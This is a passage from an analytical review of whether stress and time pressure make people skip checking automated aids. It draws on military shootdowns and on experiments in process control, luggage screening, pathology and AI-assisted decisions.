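The Defense Science Board thought that the Patriot's mostly automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had wrongly displayed a missile symbol for one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false symbols alongside the nine real ones, so 31% of symbols would have been false. At one sortie in 1,000, there would have been 41 false symbols, or 82% of the total, even though the system would have been right about 99.9% of friendly flights.

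Even so, firing at a doubtful symbol could be rational. Let *p* be the probability that the object is hostile, *M* the harm from failing to stop a hostile object, and *F* the harm from shooting down a friendly one. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If an unstopped missile would kill 20 people and the aircraft carries two, the threshold is 2 ÷ 22, or 9%. A crew could then reasonably fire even if 82% of symbols were false, because the other 18% is above the threshold. These figures are hypothetical and leave out the choice to wait. A crew with a minute available could spend part of it checking whether the object behaved like a missile, and in the Tornado's case that would probably have been enough. The count of nine real missiles also covers only ballistic missiles, so it can't be used to estimate how often an *anti-radiation* missile symbol was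 correct.

The same reasoning gives a different answer for the Vincennes. If an attack would kill 40 sailors and the aircraft might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the crew would have needed to be about 88% sure (290 ÷ 330) that it was attacking to justify firing. The unequal harm from firing wrongly and from wrongly holding fire could explain why a captain who had ruled out an airliner fired quickly, but not why his crew reported a descent that never happened.

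### Whether narrowing explains both kinds of error

The Patriot crews accepted a wrong display, whereas the Vincennes crew acted on a perceived threat even though the ship's recorded data were correct and contradicted it.

| Event | What people acted on | Evidence against it | Whether anyone consulted it | Time available | Inquiry's finding on stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Valve light and water level | Hot discharge pipe, falling pressure | They noticed the hot pipe and explained it away | Over two hours | None |
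| Vincennes | Reports of a descending F-14 | Recorded climb, civilian code, flight schedule | They misread the schedule; unclear for the rest | 3 min 40 s for the captain | "May have played a major role" |
| Tornado | Missile symbol, no IFF reply | Wider picture of the airspace | They had little access to it | About one minute | None in the public summary |
| F/A-18 | Matching reports from two batteries | Not clear from the public summary | Unknown | Short, but not specified | None reported |

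Attentional narrowing could explain both errors if the central cue was the symbol for the Patriot crew and the expectation of attack for the Vincennes crew. But unless evidence from before the errors shows that these cues were central, the explanation is circular, which is the same problem that threatens Easterbrook's hypothesis.

The Patriot crews' training taught them to trust the system, which is evidence from before the event. The evidence for the Vincennes is weaker. Crew members reported an F-14's code from their first contact with the airliner, and Rogers heard early on that a fighter had taken off, so the belief in a fighter doesn't have to be inferred from the decision to fire. But this evidence comes from the same few minutes as the errors the belief is supposed to explain, and it doesn't show how much weight each person gave the reports.

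Even if both choices are right, neither case clearly shows narrowing, which predicts that people will stop using less important information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little other information to neglect. The Vincennes crew used several cues (the identification code, the altitude and the schedule) but misread them in ways that made the aircraft seem more dangerous or gave the crew no reason to doubt that it was a threat. Their error resembles that of the AutoCAMS students who opened a reading that contradicted the aid and remembered it as agreeing.

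Expectation may explain more of these cases than narrowing does. The reactor operators expected trouble from too much water, the Patriot crews expected missiles, and the Vincennes crew expected an attack. In each case, people gave most weight to evidence of the hazard they were prepared for. This would explain why they trusted displays that matched that hazard and made errors about displays that didn't. Expectation could affect calm people in the same way, although stress might make them rely on it more. But the pattern comes from a few accidents whose outcomes were already known, so it needs testing on new cases as much as narrowing does.

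The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot's major actions. That would help only if they also had evidence worth considering. The Vincennes crew had plenty of control, and their system was tracking the airliner correctly, so the bad decision came from their involvement rather than from the data.

### What accident reports can't establish

To show that stress caused an error, an investigator needs to know what the same crew would have done without the stress. The Tornado inquiry could conclude that an IFF reply from the aircraft would have prevented its classification as a missile, because the software's rules were known. Investigators have no such rules for predicting what a calmer crew would have done.

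The frigate USS Sides tracked the same airliner as the Vincennes and judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, so the radar signals contained enough information for a correct decision. But the two ships differed in more than stress. The airliner was heading toward the Vincennes, which was in a gun battle, and the Vincennes crew had been hearing reports of an F-14. Any of these differences could explain why the two crews judged the airliner differently.

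Inquiries also start from disasters, which can make stress look more harmful than it is. Suppose 100 missile crews see a false symbol, and 80 of them are under acute stress. If eight stressed crews and two calm ones fire, investigators will find stress in 80% of the shootdowns, even though 10% of each group fired and stress made no difference. To see this, investigators would need records of the 90 crews that held their fire, but most of those events never get an inquiry. The command post that Riggs visited is known only because a reporter happened to be there.

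Nobody recorded heart rates or stress hormones in these events, so investigators had to infer stress from the danger or from the errors themselves. Danger alone doesn't establish stress, because a well-trained crew might feel able to cope. Inferring stress from the errors is circular if stress is then used to explain them. An inquiry that doesn't mention stress doesn't show that people were calm. The Defense Science Board's full report remains classified, and its public summary states that "there is often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

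The Aegis tapes have a similar gap. They show what the system tracked but, unlike the AutoCAMS logs, not which readings anyone looked at. To find that out, investigators would have to rely on what crew members remembered after learning they had shot down an airliner.

That knowledge also affects investigators. Anyone who knows that the valve at Three Mile Island was stuck can pick the discharge-pipe temperature out of a hundred alarms, but the operators didn't know which alarms mattered. The engineer's memo about Davis-Besse looks like an obvious warning for the same reason. Still, others had raised the same problem, so the commission had grounds to criticize the companies and regulators for ignoring the memo.

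Investigators also choose which of many necessary conditions to emphasize. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US officials attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its failed IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry listed the IFF failure among eight contributory factors, along with the Patriot's software criteria and the crew's training. Both accounts can be true, because removing any one of several factors might have prevented the launch. Neither account includes an estimate of how much each factor contributed, and investigators from the organization that trained the crew or bought the equipment may have reasons to emphasize some factors over others.

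Replaying the recorded data to other crews would provide some of the missing comparison. If calm crews with the same training, workload and early report of an F-14 also described the airliner as descending, stress would not be necessary to explain the error. Fogarty's suggestion that stress may have contributed would have much better support if only crews under threat made the error.

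## Experiments that combine stress with automated advice

Experiments can isolate the effect of stress in a way that accidents such as the Vincennes shootdown cannot, by giving a stressed group and an unstressed group the same faulty aid. A few studies come close to this design. Their stressors range from loud noise to a staged fire, and some don't amount to acute stress. The studies also recorded different behaviors. An operator can hand a task over to automation, accept its advice, or check the advice before accepting it, and stress could change any one of these without changing the others.

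### Handing over more work in noise

*Explicit control of adaptive automation under different levels of environmental stress* (Sauer, Kao and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 60 people ran AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system, in quiet and in noise. Participants trained for four hours and then worked for another four. They could change how much of the work the automation did. Some chose freely, some got prompts to consider a change, and some had to make a choice. In all three groups, having this control reduced the harm noise did to performance, partly because operators chose higher levels of automation in noise.

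Relying more on automation in noise can be a good decision rather than a failure of attention. Suppose an operator diagnoses 95% of faults correctly in quiet and 85% in noise, while the automation gets 92% right in both. Even with their attention fully intact, the operator should work by hand in quiet and hand over the job in noise. Handing over work could also free time for checking. The study's abstract lists measures of performance, bodily responses and subjective reactions, but no figures for how many readings operators opened. The result therefore doesn't show whether noise changed the consultation rate, *s*.

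In 2012 Sauer and colleagues published a similar experiment with 36 people. It compared automation that operators adjusted with automation that adjusted itself in response to either events or the operator's performance. Operators who set the level themselves managed the system more actively. Those whose automation responded to their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other groups, so an aid's design can add to an operator's strain. These results compare types of automation, so they don't show how noise affected checking.

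### Checking after 20 hours awake

The three researchers who ran the 2012 AutoCAMS experiments had published a study of sleep loss in 2011, and in that study they did record how participants checked the aid's diagnoses. Thirty-two engineering students each worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The aid diagnosed faults for all of them and, for half, also carried out the repair once they approved it. The researchers told everyone that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. It diagnosed 18 faults correctly in each session and then, in the second session only, misdiagnosed one more.

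The students were more tired at night. Their average rating on a seven-point sleepiness scale was 4.7, compared with 2.4 during the day, and their reactions in a simple test slowed from 293 to 309 milliseconds. Yet they checked the aid more thoroughly at night, opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% during the day, and taking about three seconds longer before sending a repair order.

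They also made fewer commission errors. Seven of the 16 students who got the wrong diagnosis during the day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 who got it at night. If sleep loss made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 4% of the time (Fisher's exact test). In the earlier formula, *s* × *d* was 0.56 during the day and 0.94 at night.

The daytime errors happened largely because students did not open all the readings they needed. The seven who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 62% of them, while all nine who caught it had opened every one. In the first 2012 experiment, by contrast, most of the students who went wrong had opened all the readings but failed to take them in.

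The result is harder to interpret because the wrong diagnosis always came in the second session, so students who got it during the day had worked their night session a week earlier. The published averages imply that these students opened roughly 87% of the necessary readings in their day session, compared with about 96% for students whose day session came first. Sleep loss may have made less difference to newcomers than to people who had already spent a session with a reliable aid. The gap could also mean that the group whose day session came second happened to include more careless checkers, and with 16 people in each group, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

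### How extra effort can protect a check

The researchers explained their result with Hockey's compensatory control model. According to the model, people who are tired or under stress protect their most important goals by trying harder or by neglecting less important ones. A researcher who measures only the main task may then miss the harm, which appears as fatigue or as neglect of a secondary task.

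The night sessions fit this account. Students rated the work as more effortful at night and did worse on one of the two secondary tasks, responding more slowly to the icon that appeared about twice a minute. They were no worse at the other, recording carbon dioxide levels on time. With the aid, they still got more than 98% of diagnoses right.

This resembles the earlier suggestion that attentional narrowing could protect a check, since the students kept up the checking they had learned to value and did worse on something less important.

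However, the model could also have explained the opposite result. In earlier studies, people who had lost a night's sleep still diagnosed faults well but gathered information in less demanding ways, so the researchers had thought tired students might save effort by relying on the aid. The model explains the students' extra checking by treating it as part of the goal they protected, but if they had checked less, it could have treated checking as a less important goal that they sacrificed. Hockey's model is open to the same charge of circularity as Easterbrook's hypothesis. Researchers could answer this charge by paying some people for thorough checks and others for quick responses to the icon, then seeing which each group protects when tired.

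Sleep loss also differs from acute stress. It builds up over hours and involves no threat that a person feels unable to handle. The students knew in advance that they would be tired and could decide to be careful, whereas a pilot gets no warning before an engine alarm. Sleep loss and fear may even have opposite effects on attention. Earlier experiments found that sleep loss weakened people's preference for central targets, while noise strengthened it. The students' extra care is good evidence that an impaired operator doesn't necessarily rely more on an aid, but it can't be used to predict what a frightened operator would do.

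### Accepting advice after a mock interview

McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, came much closer to testing acute stress. They wanted to separate stress from time pressure, which other studies had mixed together. They recruited 80 people at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, nearly all serving in the military, and gave 39 of them the stressful interview before judges and the other 41 a mild version. Cortisol in the stressed group was higher afterward by 0.84 and 0.96 standard deviations in two samples, and anxiety rose only in that group.

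Participants then did 100 rounds of a task in which they guessed whether the next number in a pattern would be 1, 2 or 3. After each guess, an "AI partner" gave its own answer and the participant made a final choice. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but the researchers described both as about 90% reliable. Every correct answer earned 40 cents, but only half the participants knew this during the task.

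McGuire and Bernkopf predicted that stress would make people rely more on the partners. They counted how often participants switched to the partner's answer after disagreeing with it. People switched to the better partner's answer more often, but stress made no significant difference overall.

An effect appeared only among the 63 men. Among men who didn't know about the money, those under stress relied on the better partner *less* than unstressed men did, by 0.81 standard deviations. Stress made no difference among men who knew about the money. Each group had about 15 men, and the researchers reported men's results separately only where they differed from the combined results, which makes a chance finding more likely. The abstract describes stress as affecting reliance on the better partner but doesn't mention that the evidence comes only from the men.

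Even a clear increase in reliance would not have shown that stressed people were being careless. Participants disagreed with their partners on 56% of rounds, as expected if their own first guesses were right about half the time, participants and partners made unrelated errors, and wrong answers were spread evenly. On those assumptions, 1,000 rounds with each partner would produce roughly the following disagreements.

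| Partner's accuracy | Disagreements | Partner right | Participant right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 525 | 450 | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 600 | 300 | 200 | 100 |

To earn as much as possible, a participant should therefore have switched every time, even with the weaker partner. McGuire and Bernkopf note that the men switched to this partner 51% to 60% of the time, close to its actual reliability. Matching the partner's accuracy in this way earns less than always switching, because when a participant and the partner disagreed, the participant was more likely to be wrong.

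The task also had no equivalent of the gauges, so once the partner had answered, participants could check the answer only against their own guess and their memory of earlier rounds. Stressed participants who knew about the money took longer to reject advice than to accept it. McGuire and Bernkopf interpret the slow rejections as a sign of more deliberate thinking. They may be right, but hesitating over a guess is different from looking up evidence.

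### Advice in an imagined health emergency

In *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026) induced stress by having 36 people read a text about the COVID-19 pandemic and spend three minutes imagining themselves in the situation it described. The participants were divided into three groups of 12, and each group read a text of different severity. Negative emotion and skin conductance, a measure of sweating, both rose significantly in the group with the most severe text, but neither rose significantly in the group with the mildest.

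Participants next made choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to buy, and an AI advisor recommended an option after each choice. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they changed their minds to follow it. The largest reported gap was in buying supplies for a group of people, where the most stressed participants accepted 55% of conflicting recommendations and the least stressed accepted 30%. A rough 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from −4 to +54 percentage points, so the experiment was too small to show that stress had no effect or to rule out a very large one. Each task had only five questions, so a single change of mind could move a person's score by 20 percentage points or more.

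Yang and colleagues also measured blood oxygen at 19 points over the front of the brain. When the advisor joined in, the number of points with a significant increase fell from nine to four in the high-stress group and rose from three to seven in the low-stress group. Counting significant points within each group doesn't test whether the groups differed, and lower activity wouldn't show what someone had failed to consider, so these results don't establish that stressed people stopped thinking once they had advice. The questions had no correct answers, so nobody could make a commission error by following the advisor, and the task gave participants no independent source to check.

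### Following a robot out of a smoky building

In an experiment at Georgia Tech, people could check a robot's guidance against a sign on a door. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), Paul Robinette and his colleagues asked 42 volunteers, mostly college students, to follow the robot to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. While the volunteers were reading with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm.

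*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* describes an experiment in which volunteers opened a door and saw a robot pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. The way they had come in was marked with exit signs, but all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot. Across the main experiment and smaller follow-up studies, 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it, and three left by the marked exit, according to Robinette's totals in R&D World.

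Following the robot in the main experiment may have been reasonable, since the smoke was in the hallway people had entered through and the robot was pointing to another exit. The follow-up studies provide better evidence of misplaced reliance, because some volunteers still obeyed when the robot directed them toward a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers had expected people not to follow a robot that had already made mistakes on the way to the conference room, but those mistakes did little to deter them. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, students became much more careful after seeing their aid fail.

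It is unclear whether stress made people follow the robot, because everyone in the emergency met the smoke and the alarm, so there was no calm group for comparison. Georgia Tech's account contrasts the result with earlier simulation research, in which people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. But those studies lacked a realistic emergency and may have differed in other ways too. Even a calm group might not have revealed an effect of stress in the main experiment, because everyone followed the robot, just as every pilot shut down the engine in the simulated fire.

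The smoke and alarm were meant to create urgency, but Georgia Tech's account describes no measure of participants' fear. An alarm alone is poor evidence of fear. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that people in emergencies tend to form crowds and follow them calmly. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* summarizes explanations not involving fear that Robinette and his colleagues also considered: participants may have known they weren't in danger, wanted to be polite, or thought that following the robot was part of the experiment.

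### Stress and checking in separate experiments

The table compares the studies on the points that matter for cross-checking.

| Stressor | Evidence that it worked | How often the aid was right | What the researchers recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (2011) | Bodily and subjective measures, without figures in the abstract | Not given in the abstract | Level of automation chosen | More automation in noise |
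| Sleep loss | Sleepiness ratings and slower reactions | 18 of 19 faults in the second session | Readings opened, wrong diagnoses accepted | More checking, fewer errors |
| Mock interview | Higher cortisol and anxiety | 90% or 60% of rounds | Advice accepted after disagreement | No overall effect |
| Imagined health emergency | More negative emotion and sweating | No correct answers | Advice accepted after disagreement | No significant effect |
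| Smoke and fire alarm | None described | Some people saw it fail beforehand | Exit taken | Nearly everyone followed the robot, with no calm group |

The two experiments with the best evidence that participants were acutely stressed measured only whether people accepted advice, and the experiment that best recorded checking used tiredness rather than acute stress. None of the three therefore shows that acute stress makes people skip an independent source. The effects on reliance were also mixed. Operators in noise delegated more, but the sleep-deprived students checked more, and the mock interview's only significant effect on acceptance was to reduce it in a subgroup of men.

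Practical difficulties may help explain the gap. Researchers usually let an aid build up a good record before it fails, and in the sleep-loss experiment the 18 correct diagnoses took two hours. The effects of a mock interview mostly fade within an hour, so much of the stress would have worn off before the aid made its mistake. Noise and tiredness, by contrast, last the whole session. One solution is to let people get used to the aid, then stress them and present the wrong output soon afterward. McGuire and Bernkopf did part of this by having participants practice with both partners before the interview.

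Such experiments also need many participants, because people stop trusting an aid that fails often, so each person can be shown only a few errors. If each participant gets just one wrong diagnosis, the researcher learns only whether that person accepted it. The earlier estimate from memory research was that stress might raise the share of accepted errors from 28% to 33%. An experiment would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. Recording how many readings each person opened gives more information per participant and could reveal a change in *s* with far fewer people.

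In *The Effect of Automated Agents on Individual Performance Under Induced Stress*, people worked under time pressure and distracting sounds alongside automated agents doing the same task. The participants focused on immediate concerns and had trouble considering several options, which resembles attentional narrowing. But the researchers attributed the change to working with the agents. The agents also gave no advice that participants could check.

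In a student project at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, Elek proposes to give 24 people driving instructions that are sometimes wrong, under high or low stress. Some will believe the instructions come from AI and others from ordinary automation. Elek hypothesizes that stress will make people obey more often, especially if they think they are using AI. The stress will come from conversation during the drive, which also gives people a second task, so workload could produce the same result without any fear. The plan includes measuring how often drivers obey and how often they detect errors. To find out whether drivers who miss an error failed to look or failed to understand, the researchers would also have to record what the drivers looked at before they turned.

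## Time limits in luggage screening and pathology

A deadline can stop people from checking an aid even if it doesn't affect their attention. Suppose a pilot normally reads four gauges after an alarm and spends three seconds on each, or 12 seconds in all. If the pilot has only ten seconds to decide, they can't finish reading the fourth gauge, even if they are calm and read the first three as carefully as ever, so the consultation rate, *s*, falls.

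To find out whether attention has also narrowed, a researcher could compare the hurried pilot's ten seconds with the first ten seconds of an unhurried check. If the pilot reads the same gauges in the same order, the deadline has only cut the check short. If the pilot instead stares at the alarm for eight seconds and glances at one gauge, the deadline has changed which cues the pilot uses. That change could be narrowing or a plan, since a calm pilot who knows time is short might go straight to the most informative gauge. A pilot who acts after five of the ten seconds is rushing, and lack of time can't fully explain the unread gauges.

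Researchers have tested time limits with several kinds of aid, assigning longer and shorter ones, whereas everyone in the packing experiment by Doroc and colleagues had the same 40 seconds. The studies that varied the time limit did not vary the threat, so their results are about time pressure rather than acute stress.

### How time pressure can improve accuracy

People sometimes perform better with an aid when they are short of time. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes 2009 research by Rice and Keller in which people used a highly reliable aid. With enough time, they tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow it and did as well as the aid or better. The 2013 study also varied how hard the target was to find, and time pressure helped less with easy targets.

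A hypothetical example shows how both results could arise. The aid is right about 95% of images. A person forms their own judgment and, when it differs from the aid's, sometimes follows the aid. They are equally likely to do so whether the aid is right or wrong, and their errors are unrelated to the aid's.

| Hypothetical case | Person's own accuracy | Disagreements in which they follow the aid | Final accuracy | Aid's wrong outputs they accept |
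|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard target, ample time | 80% | 30% | 84.5% | 44.0% |
| Hard target, short limit | 65% | 90% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Easy target, ample time | 98% | 30% | 97.1% | 31.4% |
| Easy target, short limit | 95% | 90% | 95.0% | 90.5% |

On hard targets, the short limit makes the person's own judgment worse, but their final error rate falls from 15.5% to 8% because they defer more often to the aid, which is more accurate. On easy targets, the person was already more accurate than the aid, so deferring to it lowers accuracy. In both cases, the person accepts at least twice as many of the aid's wrong outputs. Checking can therefore drop sharply while accuracy improves, and a researcher who measures only accuracy would miss the drop.

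Anyone who outperformed the aid in Rice and Keller's research can't have been following it blindly, because they must have overridden it occasionally and been right more often than wrong when they did.

### Uncovering luggage X-rays with a mouse

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of the evidence people looked at. The 45 people in the final sample, who had no screening experience, searched 240 X-ray images for a gun or knife. One group had ten seconds per image and the other had five. For half the images, an aid first showed a red or green signal to indicate whether the bag contained a weapon, but it didn't show where the weapon was. The aid was right 85% of the time.

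The computer showed each image for a fifth of a second and then covered it in gray. Participants used the mouse to move a small window that uncovered about 6% of the image at a time. The image was their independent source, so the area they uncovered indicates how much of it they consulted.

People given ten seconds were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for people given five. The short limit mainly made people miss weapons. Rieger and colleagues conclude that hurried people wanted more evidence before reporting one. However, the researchers counted running out of time as an answer of "no threat", so some of the misses may have been unfinished searches. The aid lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 86.3%, which is unsurprising because unaided people were already more accurate than the aid.

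Rieger and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with the aid. They looked instead for signs that the aid made more difference under the short limit, and found none on any measure. This is weak evidence against greater reliance, because hurried people were about as accurate as the aid, so following it more often would hardly have changed their overall accuracy. The kinds of error are more informative. In every 60 images the aid made nine errors, eight of them false alarms, so people who relied on it more should have reported more weapons. Hurried people reported fewer, although the rule about running out of time could have hidden an increase.

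The short limit reduced the area people uncovered only when the bag contained no weapon. A person who finds a knife can stop looking, but clearing a bag properly means searching all of it. Judging from the published averages, people in the ten-second group took about 6.5 seconds to clear a bag correctly, which is more time than the five-second group had. People in the five-second group partly made up for the shorter limit by uncovering the image about 30% faster. Lack of time alone would produce this pattern of a faster search that ends early.

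People also uncovered less of a weapon-free bag when they had the aid. The time limit can't explain this difference, because it was the same with and without the aid. The analysis may understate how far some people stopped checking, because Rieger and colleagues excluded three people from the five-second group who, in the second half of the session, either gave no answers or answered without uncovering anything.

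The position of the weapons provides the best evidence that the time limit affected *which* cues people used. In each half of the session, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. People with ten seconds were equally accurate wherever the weapon was, but people with five were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when it was outside the usual quarter. Rieger and colleagues suggest that time pressure made people search by rule of thumb. But people found weapons in the usual quarter faster under both limits, so the unhurried group probably started there too. The hurried group may have searched in the same order and run out of time before reaching the rest. Mouse paths would help settle this, but the published results include only the area uncovered and the speed.

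In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey used a similar mouse method with letters hidden in a simulated medical image and a highly reliable aid. Time pressure made people worse at detecting the letters only when they didn't have the aid. But people searched less under time pressure, and they also searched less when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey infer that they followed the aid without checking thoroughly. People using the aid still did worse than the aid alone, so their own judgment made the results worse overall.

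### One pathology experiment in three papers

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other pathology staff member to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 images. Some genetic tests need a minimum percentage of tumor cells, and a laboratory that overestimates it may trust a false negative result.

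The experts first made their estimates alone. Two weeks later they assessed the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes the same design, with the same number of experts in each profession and the same averages. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach and colleagues say they are extending the first paper's analysis of the experimental data. The three papers therefore count as one experiment, and their agreement is not independent confirmation.

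The countdown created urgency and also limited how long experts could see the evidence. According to the paper by Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, the screen blurred both the tissue image and the AI's panel after 7.5 seconds, although experts could still enter an estimate after that. Judging a whole image of cells takes longer than reading and remembering the AI's number, so the blurring probably removed more of the independent evidence than of the advice. That could have made experts rely more on the AI even if their attention was unchanged, and nobody recorded which parts of the image they examined.

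To measure the weight experts gave the advice, the researchers divided the distance between the first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the AI's:

advice weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|).

If an expert first estimates 20%, the AI's figure is 40% and the final estimate is 30%, the weight given to the AI's figure is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. Ignoring the AI gives a weight of 0, and adopting its figure gives 1. In the 2026 analysis, the average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. In the 2024 papers, the averages were 0.49 and 0.55. The difference is small. With the 2026 weights, the expert in this example would end at 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it.

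The measure ignores the direction of a change. An expert who moves from 20% to 10% when the AI's figure is 40% gets a weight of 0.25, even though they moved away from the advice. Estimates made two weeks apart would also differ somewhat without any advice, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show by how much. If the countdown made estimates more erratic, it could have raised the measured weight without making anyone rely more on the AI.

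Rosbach and colleagues also used a regression that takes direction into account. The weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the countdown, and the weight of the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This supports the first result but has a similar weakness. If the first estimate is more erratic, it predicts the final one less well, and the AI's estimate can then predict the final one better because both reflect what is in the image.

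Relying more on the AI under the countdown could also have been sensible. Experts working alone were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. Suppose the AI's typical error was also 13.6 points and unrelated to theirs. The weight that minimizes the expected squared error is

(own error)² ÷ ((own error)² + (AI's error)²),

which gives 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. The observed increase was about this large. The AI's actual errors varied a lot from image to image, and the experts may not have reasoned this way, but people whose own judgment has become worse have good reason to give advice more weight.

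Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues found that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, here meaning a tendency to accept wrong advice close to one's own wrong estimate. They measured how much the final estimate's distance from the AI's figure increased with the first estimate's distance from it. This slope fell from 0.65 to 0.56 with the countdown. An expert who gave all advice the same weight, regardless of its distance from the first estimate, would have a slope of one minus that weight. The fall could therefore be the same increase in advice weight, measured in another way.

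### How often experts were misled, and by how much

Rosbach and colleagues counted a case of automation bias when an expert's first estimate of the share of tumor cells was right, but the AI's estimate and the expert's estimate with AI help were both wrong. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumor cells for one common DNA test.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
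|---|---|---|
| Correct first estimates overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average error in all AI-aided estimates | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

The AI led experts to the wrong side of the threshold in about 7% of aided estimates, both with and without the countdown. With so few cases, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to +4 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a substantial change.

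The frequency and size of the errors can change independently. Suppose the true share is 20%, and an expert who first estimated 22% sees an AI figure of 45%. Final estimates of 27% and 43% would each count as one case of automation bias, but the first is off by 7 points and the second by 23. Both estimates lead to the same mistake about whether the sample qualifies for the DNA test. The size of the error matters more when a doctor uses the percentage itself.

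All three papers are cautious enough about how often automation bias occurred, but the first and third also claim that time pressure made it more severe, based on only 19 cases in each condition. The increase was 8.4 points, with a rough 95% interval from −4 to +21. The two sets of cases may also have included different images, so the increase could reflect larger AI errors in the countdown cases.

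The 7% is a share of all estimates made with the AI, including those where the AI was right, so experts must have accepted a higher share of its wrong advice. The AI also moved experts from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one 29 times and reduced their average error overall.

### Hurrying more than the limit requires

Two earlier studies with online workers had mixed results. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The screen showed all the symptoms and treatment rules, so people could check the AI's recommendation, which was the best choice 60% of the time. A timer showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which people could exceed. Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations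 that people adopted.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked in alternating blocks with and without the timer. When the recommendation appeared along with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, not a significant difference. But people who had worked with the timer kept hurrying after it disappeared, so the untimed blocks were a poor comparison. Those blocks had no time limit or countdown, so people seem to have carried over a quicker way of working that they had learned in the timed ones.

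The second experiment, with 316 people, avoided this problem by giving each person either a timer throughout or none. Overreliance on recommendations shown with the puzzle rose significantly, from 41% without the timer to 59% with it. Accuracy scores, which gave half credit for second-best medicines, were similar at 77% and 74%. Without any AI, they were 66% and 51%. The AI seems to have limited the drop in scores under the timer, even though people caught fewer of its errors.

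In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time. A correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus, but for some reviews only if it came within 30 seconds.

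Workers averaged 30 seconds per review without a time limit and 20 seconds with one. The limit was just about long enough for a typical unhurried judgment, and workers left a third of it unused on average. Haduong and Smith attribute the drop in performance to rushing, which they suggest came from anxiety about the timer. They did not report measuring anxiety or which parts of the reviews people read, so narrowed attention could also explain the drop.

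The effect of the time limit depended on how the AI explained its advice, and was clearest when ChatGPT wrote the explanation. Under the limit, workers were then less likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, and less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Together, these declines suggest that workers got worse at telling good advice from bad, which is closer to a fall in the recognition rate, *d*, than to the greater reliance on the AI that Haduong and Smith propose. Greater reliance should have made workers accept more of the AI's *correct* advice.

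For other reviews, workers lost 80 cents for a wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, as one would expect if they had been saving effort before. Their accuracy hardly changed. People working alone get only about 55% of these reviews right, so spending longer on one may not help much.

### Advice after a first judgment

A person who has to answer before seeing the aid's output must rely on the evidence first, and then has an independent answer to compare with the aid's. If they see the output first, they can accept it without looking at the evidence. A deadline also tends to cut short the last step, which is checking the output if they saw it first, or reconsidering their own answer if they saw it second.

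In two luggage-screening experiments, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, with or without an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before the inspection, and the shorter limit reduced performance both with and without the aid. In the other, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit reduced performance only for people working without the aid. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed to this contrast. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

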